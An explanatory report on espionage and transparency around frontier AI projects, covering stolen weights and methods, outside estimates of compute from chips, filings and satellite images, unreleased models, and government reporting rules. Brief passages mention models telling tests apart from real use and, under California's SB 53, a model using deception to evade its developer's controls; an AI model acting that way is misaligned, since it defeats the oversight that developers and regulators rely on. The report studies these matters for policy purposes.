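# Espionage and Transparency in Frontier AI Development

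## What is there to find out about a frontier AI project, and who wants to know?

A frontier model is an AI model with general capability at or near the highest yet reached. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models and keep much of the work secret. Rival firms, foreign intelligence services, the companies' own governments, outside researchers and the public all want to know more than the companies tell them. Some read what the companies publish or ask for access, while others hire away staff or break into computers.

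The secrets are worth a great deal of money. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The secrets also matter to states, because some analysts believe that the first country to build AI as able as the most competent humans could dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this belief in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but warn governments against racing because of it.

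### How a frontier model comes about

Developers need compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the safety report on the law blog Inside Privacy. One chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many.

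The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the network has learned.

A developer builds a frontier model in stages, and each stage involves something it would rather keep secret. Teams first collect and clean the data. Much of it comes from the open internet, so the secret is mostly which sources they choose and how they filter the data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. At this stage the developer has to protect the network's design, the settings of the run and the first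 set of weights worth stealing.

In post-training, developers refine the base model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The recipes for this stage have become more valuable because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Developers test the model as they go, so for a while only they know what it can do. They may then use it inside the company before any public release, or without one, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists.

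### Five kinds of information

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Bostrom, considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, divides information about AI projects into technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. For studying espionage, it helps to separate a model's weights, the algorithmic insights behind it, its level of capability, the inputs used to build it, and the developer's plans.

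A frontier model's weights are a file that runs to terabytes. The American research organisation RAND (2024) chose them as the asset to guard because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, computation and research. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief pays only the running cost, but still needs chips and a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. With these, the thief can use the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it for other purposes. The difficulty of the theft depends on both the attacker and the defences, which RAND grades on matching five-step scales.

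Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them methods for training a base model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. An insight may be a trick that one engineer can explain to another in a few sentences, or a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code.

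The study found that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, improvements in such know-how halved the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At that rate, a given amount of compute becomes about 2.8 times as effective each year (2^(12/8)). A developer one year behind on methods but otherwise equal would therefore need nearly three times the compute for the same result. Frontier developers have also raised their training compute about fivefold a year, so the two trends together increase effective compute roughly fourteenfold a year.

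Using a stolen insight to improve models requires chips, data and capable engineers. A holder without them can still sell the insight to someone better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that made chatbots usable. Someone who had obtained it before its publication would have had no new model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

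Capability is what the model can do. Information about it may be a table of test scores, a demonstration, or a remark by someone who has used the model. A competitor can use this information to time a release or shift its research, and a government can use it to decide how urgently to act. Some uncertainty about a rival's position would remain even if nobody kept secrets, because developers do not fully know what their own models can do. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice, and adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

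Inputs are the chips, electricity, staff and money that a project consumes. They leave traces in purchase contracts, construction sites, accounts and job advertisements. An observer can use them to estimate roughly how large a model a developer could train, but the estimate becomes less reliable as methods improve. Even an accurate figure can mislead about the scale of a project if it covers only part of the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute, noting that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, about ninety times as much.

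Plans cover what a developer or a government intends to do, including release dates, research priorities, forecasts, the conditions under which it would pause, and whom its executives intend to meet. A case from October 2026 suggests that spies may want this information as much as technology. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The court filing alleges that he also used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which officials would probably meet Saudi ministers, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint, reports that he is charged only with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting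 as a foreign agent. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

### Seeing progress and acquiring the means to match it

Knowing how far a rival has progressed is not enough to match it. An intelligence service that learns of a rival's unreleased model and its test scores may have good reason to worry, but it still has no model to run or method to follow. A competitor that obtains the weights or the methods can use them if it has enough chips and engineers. However, a thief with the weights of one model can study that model and still know nothing about its successor, which may already be in training.

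Arguments about secrecy in AI often fail to distinguish between learning how far a project has got and stealing the means to copy it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, poses a dilemma for an American superintelligence project: if espionage works, adversaries may keep pace, and if it doesn't, the project may provoke military intervention. This leaves out the case in which rivals can see the project's progress but can't steal what they need to copy it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar case in its proposed research questions, which include how much security AI projects should have, given that relatively weak security would let countries watch each other while strong security would keep weights and key secrets from spreading.

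A company probably could not arrange its defences so neatly, because the two sorts of information are kept in the same places. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4; the company says the intruder reached only chat channels open to all staff. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that most of its code sat in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including ones unrelated to their own work. Someone reading it would learn both what the company is working on and how it does that work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository contains no model weights.

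Outsiders have since got into that repository. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers did so in July 2026, after using an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts. In October another security start-up, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have reached Anthropic chat channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models, but Anthropic described the data as some business contacts and basic account records. The public knows of both intrusions because the intruders announced them. An intelligence service would have kept quiet, so published cases are a poor guide to how often this happens.

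The gap between knowing about a capability and having it also narrows with time. Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply each year, because chips improve, methods become more efficient and know-how leaks out (Sytsma, 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*). Some insights are also visible in the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Competitors could notice this idea and reverse-engineer it. A subtle change to the training procedure, by contrast, may leave no sign that outsiders could detect. Someone who steals a model's weights may also learn from them some of the techniques used to produce them.

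### The observers

Rival frontier firms have the chips and engineers to use an algorithmic insight at once, so methods are probably worth more to them than another company's weights, which they would have to run in secret. They also want to know release dates. Staff who change employers know much of this, and some companies allege that departing staff have taken files as well. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over such a claim, and xAI sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. Firms can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

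Foreign states have reason to want all five kinds. Knowing a project's capability and plans helps them judge whether the balance of power is shifting, and its weights and methods could help their own developers catch up. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic warned investors in a stock-market filing that people applying for jobs under false identities had targeted it and would continue to. In the role-playing exercises that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes, theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves in every game. These moves reflect what players think states would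 do, so they are weak evidence of what states are doing.

The home government wants to know what the models can do, what dangers they bring and whether foreigners are stealing them. It can ask for this information or legislate to get it, whereas a foreign state has to spy. It also has its own interest in keeping AI secrets from others, and FBI director Kash Patel has described protecting them as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, and least about models they deploy internally.

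Independent evaluators, meaning outside researchers and public bodies that test models, need access to the system and to the developer's own test results, but they have little use for their own copy of the weights. Companies cite trade secrets in response to requests for openness, and the safety report accepts that some limits on disclosure are necessary for that reason. The public mostly wants to know what risks it faces, and has to rely on released products, company statements and the press. According to the simulation paper, people with only public information in 2024 probably had a limited or flawed picture of the race.

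The table below lists each kind of information, the observers who have the most reason to seek it, and the routes they are most likely to use. An observer may use several routes at once.

| Information | Who wants it most | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign states; firms behind the frontier | Computer intrusion; an insider with access; open download if the developer publishes them |
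| Algorithmic insights | Rival firms; foreign states | Staff changing jobs; conversation; theft of code and documents; study of the released model |
| Capability reached | All five observers | Use of released models; test scores; for unreleased models, disclosure to officials or evaluators, and leaks |
| Inputs | Foreign states; rival firms; the home government | Company accounts; construction and power supply; chip sales; job advertisements |
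| Plans and intentions | Foreign states; rival firms; the home government | Public statements; official contacts; informants; eavesdropping |

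## What can be learned from outside without any secret access?

An observer who breaks no law and has no inside contact can still learn a good deal about a frontier project, because companies leave public traces when they sell models, recruit staff, raise money and put up very large buildings. A released model is good evidence of capability, but it comes late, and the developer may already be using a better one internally. A construction site can reveal the scale of a project a year or more ahead, though not how good the resulting model will be.

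### Released models

Anyone with an account can test a new model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and compare it with other models. High scores may partly reflect memorization, because the test questions or close variants of them may have been in the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed this overlap.

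Outsiders can also learn something about a model's design from how it behaves. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how long four closed models took to begin answering as the input grew longer. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the delay grew with the square of the input length for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and almost in proportion to the length for two of Anthropic's Claude models. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so twice the text means four times the comparisons. Anthropic therefore probably uses a different design, but the timings don't show which one.

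When a developer publishes a model's weights, as several Chinese companies do, outsiders can count the parameters (the weights and other learned numbers) and study the architecture directly. They can't see how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe.

### Papers and voluntary disclosure

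Papers and company posts used to contain enough detail for an outsider to work out a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, uses OpenAI's 2020 model ImageGPT as an example. OpenAI wrote that training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. That chip can do 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch assumed training ran at 30% of that speed, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

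Leading developers now seldom publish such details. Most models are released without their training code, and for those tracked in 2025, developers most often provided access through their own servers, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a report on Stanford's annual AI Index.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies choose to disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which people build other products. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each a question about what the company has made public. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. The team asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information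 itself for six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's fell by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six points or fewer.

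Part of the fall may have come from new indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed them for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press report published in October, when this edition was still the latest, also advises caution for this reason. However, companies did become less willing to take part, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some also stopped publishing facts they had given earlier. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025.

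These disclosures are less useful to a rival judging a frontier project than the scores suggest. A company can earn the same point for publishing its whistleblower policy as for publishing its training compute. Training data and compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and are not at the frontier.

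### Job advertisements

A company has to describe some of its plans to recruit the people who will carry them out. Epoch AI counted 21 open posts related to custom chips on OpenAI's careers page and none on that of Anthropic, which had no chip project of its own. Job advertisements can also reveal what a developer fears its models may soon be able to do. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic job titles that name the exact harm the new employee would work on. A spokesperson said the company needed to be this specific to find the right candidates.

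The job advertisements appear before a team has produced anything, but they are hard to interpret. Twenty open posts may belong to a large team that is growing or to one that doesn't exist yet, and a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none. Changes over months are probably more informative than any one day's list, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of both firms' postings that can be used to track them.

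### Spending and stock-market filings

Publicly traded companies have to publish accounts, and false statements in them carry legal penalties. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026 and had to release detailed figures on revenue and spending. For Anthropic's 2025 finances, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of the company's own projections, which included $4.1 billion in spending on training compute. Epoch calculated that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, based on revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%.

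One company's filing can also reveal details of another's business. In May 2026, the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), showed that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Second-hand accounts differ on which SpaceX sites would supply it. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* mentions both Colossus sites, whereas Your AI Reference's *Anthropic Confidentially Files Draft S-1 with SEC* (2026), citing CNBC, mentions only Colossus 1. The full term would cost up to $45 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the contract is weak evidence of Anthropic's capacity in 2028.

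Companies publish their accounts weeks or months after spending the money. They announce investment plans earlier, but those plans cover much more than frontier training. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and some of that pays for leases and power contracts for later years. These companies also serve many customers besides frontier AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

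### Chip shipments

Chipmakers report their sales each quarter, and analysts use the figures to estimate how much compute is entering the market. They also have to account for the speed of each chip, because new ones do more work. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, by Epoch AI's estimate. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, but the computing power of the shipments doubled. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second.

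Epoch AI assumes that chips start work about one quarter after their sale, so shipments give a little warning of new capacity. Shipment records show who bought the chips but not always who uses them, and they omit smuggled chips. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Analysts therefore have to combine sales data with filings, press reports and developers' disclosures to work out who uses the chips.

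OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its capacity over time in units of power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. The estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.6 million, with a wider interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. The intervals overlap, so outsiders can't be sure which of the two had more compute.

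### Satellite images, power and cooling

Large data centres are easy to see from above. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and analysts can follow the work in commercial satellite images. Estimates from these images apply to sites that companies build openly, but a government that wanted to conceal a site would take precautions.

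Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation estimates the size of a site. Its analysts find the location through news reports, company announcements and permit records, or by searching images of the area. They recognise an AI data centre by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Images taken over time show when builders clear the land, put on roofs and install the cooling.

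The cooling equipment also allows an estimate of power. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site needs enough cooling to remove it. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and look up the likely capacity in a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate IT power, meaning the power that the computing equipment can use:

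IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

Permits can also show what developers plan to build. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so operators in the United States normally need a permit that gives the number and capacity of the machines. The data company Cleanview found that these permits often list turbine models that developers leave out of their press releases. Where several sources exist, analysts can check them against each other. Epoch had six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They gave figures between 139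 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Epoch reports that about 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch also reports that its analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious external fans.

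In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 MW. By November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Abilene was third with 824 MW, slightly more than the city of San Diego's average demand. If the estimate for Colossus 2 were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, its capacity could be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW, so the true order could be different.

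The database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%, and most of its sites are in the United States. Outsiders may measure a site well without knowing who uses it. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic now uses it. Satellite images would not have revealed that deal, which investors learned about from the prospectus.

### From power to training compute

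Suppose images and permits point to a data centre with a total power of 100 MW. An H100 chip draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kW per chip. The site could therefore hold about 71,000 H100s.

Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data, so 40% is a reasonable guess. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then:

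71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about twice 10^26 FLOP, a level the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| True power is 1.4 times lower or higher | 1.6 × 10^26 or 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Chips achieve 30% or 50% of rated speed | 1.7 × 10^26 or 2.8 × 10^26 |
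| The run lasts 30 or 180 days | 0.7 × 10^26 or 4.4 × 10^26 |
| The developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Each H100-equivalent needs 2.1 or 1.1 kW | 1.5 × 10^26 or 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Only half the site works on the run | 1.1 × 10^26 |

OpenAI's disclosed power at the end of 2025 works out at about 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent. The November revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies about 2.1 kW for Huawei's Horinger data centre in China, where the chips do less computation for the same electricity. An observer who mistakes the type of chip can therefore misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of nearly two, even with a perfect measurement of its power.

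Errors may also combine. With a low power estimate, 30% utilisation and a 30-day run on half the site, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With a high power estimate, 50% utilisation and a 180-day run in 8-bit arithmetic on the whole site, it is about 1.5 × 10^27, almost eighty times as much. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but satellites cannot measure the length of the run or the share of the site it uses.

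An image also can't show whether a site is training models or serving customers, because both use the same chips and produce the same heat. Epoch AI warns that its figures show how much power a site could draw, not how much it does draw, and that a site may run many jobs at once for several users. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern continued, final runs used less than a quarter of its compute in 2025.

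Drones with thermal cameras can help show when a site has started work, but they would not show whether its chips are training models or serving customers. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak demand to save money, so some of its chips probably switch between the two within a single day.

### Estimates for the closed models of 2026

An analyst can estimate a particular model's training compute from the chips used and how long training took, as in the example above. Counting the operations is better if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. A standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token it processes in training. Developers of closed models rarely publish either the parameter count or the token count.

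Without these details, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows, but the estimate depends on how efficient the developer's methods are. At the rate of improvement described earlier, a model could reach the same score a year later with about a third of the compute, so a comparison with older models would make its training compute look nearly three times as large as it was. The estimate would be too low for a model that scored poorly for the compute it used. GPT-4.5 was very large, but in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

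Epoch labels its estimates of training compute "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, with 90% probability. The top of a speculative range is therefore nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch labels its GPT-4 estimate speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

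Outside estimates of training compute still extend to 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch's database to chart the largest training runs up to August of that year, but cautions that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change. Well-documented estimates for named closed models from 2026 are much harder to find. In *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor guesses at model sizes from the memory of the machines that would run them. By this method, Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, might have between 300 and 900 billion. Even if these guesses are right, calculating the training compute also requires the amount of training data and the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

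## Who sees the models that are not released?

The public can test a model only after its release, and developers usually use their most advanced systems internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the same of future systems, including any that match or surpass human abilities.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney in AI Frontiers, says developers usually wait months before releasing a model. They use the time for safety tests and refinement, which Acharya and Delaney welcome. But the two expect companies to hold back models that can do the work of engineers and researchers, because such a model gives its developer a bigger lead if rivals can't buy access to it. Some important systems might therefore never be released.

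### Claude Mythos Preview

The public learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by accident. The company had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store, and Fortune (2026) reported the post's contents on 26 March. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the store also held details of the retreat. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the most capable model it had built and that some customers had early access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also tested an early version in March.

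When Anthropic formally announced Mythos Preview in April, the model had been available inside the company for at least six weeks. Anthropic was worried about the model's ability to find security flaws, so it limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. Acharya and Delaney had recommended using the time before release this way, as an "adaptation buffer".

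Fortune (2026) described a report that a group had been using the restricted model without permission since its release, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

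Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class for the general public, on 9 June (Fortune, 2026). That was 75 days after the leak, so Anthropic's staff had a model of this class for about three months, perhaps longer, before the public could use one.

### The model behind the mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI has more often revealed its internal models on purpose, by publishing mathematics they produced. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In May an unreleased model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and an internal version of a model called Astra later solved ten more open problems, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. These may have been different models or successive versions of the same one.

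OpenAI confirmed Astra's name around the beginning of August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had demonstrated the model to politicians and regulators in Washington that week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. The public got access about a month later, when GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September.

Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a stronger, internal model had solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a second-hand summary, OpenAI called this model "significantly more capable" than Astra. Anyone who judged OpenAI's abilities by the newly launched Astra would have underestimated them.

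On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the internal model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, but did not disclose the model's name or the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI said it was working to release the model. On 17 November it launched a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On 29 November, 82 days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the mathematics model as unreleased. The 82 days do not include any time OpenAI used the model before September.

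The manuscripts are good evidence that the model is strong at mathematics, but OpenAI chose what to show. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders also can't judge from proofs how well the model could carry out a cyberattack or speed up AI research, abilities that matter more to a government than mathematics does.

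The public knows about these models because of a leak and because OpenAI wanted to publish its results. A developer that avoided leaks and published nothing could keep a model secret for much longer, so the known periods of secrecy may be shorter than is typical.

### What governments and evaluators learn

The table lists the main ways governments and independent evaluators can learn of an unreleased model without waiting for a leak.

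| Channel | What the company shows or reports, and to whom | When | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Models for testing, to a centre in the Commerce Department | Before public release, by arrangement | If the company offers the model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models for testing, to the institute | By arrangement | If the company offers the model |
| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries and serious incidents, to the state's emergency office | Quarterly; 15 days or 24 hours after discovering an incident | Yes |
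| New York's RAISE Act | Risk reports and safety incidents, to the state | From January 2027; 72 hours for incidents | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk reports and serious incidents, to the European AI Office | Around release; within days of an incident | Yes, for models meant for the EU |
| White House accord | Internal controls, to an outside auditor | No known schedule | Unclear |
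| Embedded evaluators | Whatever access the company grants | While they work there | Potentially |
| Whistleblowers | Evidence of danger or lawbreaking, to officials | At any time | Yes |

The US centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government has since renamed. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Officials from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

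Some federal officials therefore see unreleased models, which partly answers Acharya and Delaney's 2025 complaint that policymakers were "flying blind". But the companies take part voluntarily, and in May the centre still had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The same article cites reports that Mythos had led the administration to consider a compulsory review before release. The testing framework the White House finalised in August was voluntary, and officials had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

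Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of only $10 million a year. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear politicians could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

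Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget. In April it rated OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 the best model in the world on individual cyber tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* judged GPT-5.5 similar to or slightly worse than Mythos, which was then unreleased, at carrying out a cyberattack. A government institute that publishes its findings can thus help the public judge a model that few people have used.

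California's SB 53 goes further than the testing agreements by requiring large developers to report on models they use only internally. Every quarter, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that this definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

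Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to METR, these incidents include a model using deception to get round its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if that access leads to death or injury. If a foreign state copied the weights and nobody was killed or injured, the company would not have to tell California under this rule.

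An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several ways legislators weakened the bill before it passed. They removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must still publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they can redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

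New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, interprets it as requiring companies to report the risks of using models internally, as SB 53 and the EU's code also do. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes one standard to satisfy all three. A company would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would have to argue that this use was safe, considering both what the AI might do on its own and what a malicious insider might do with it.

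The EU's rules for the most powerful models apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and deploy it in the EU or plan to. The code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, and the European AI Office was due to begin enforcement in August 2026, according to METR (2026). The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, so it should cover a theft that SB 53 would not. But a model that a company never intends to offer in the EU may fall outside the rules.

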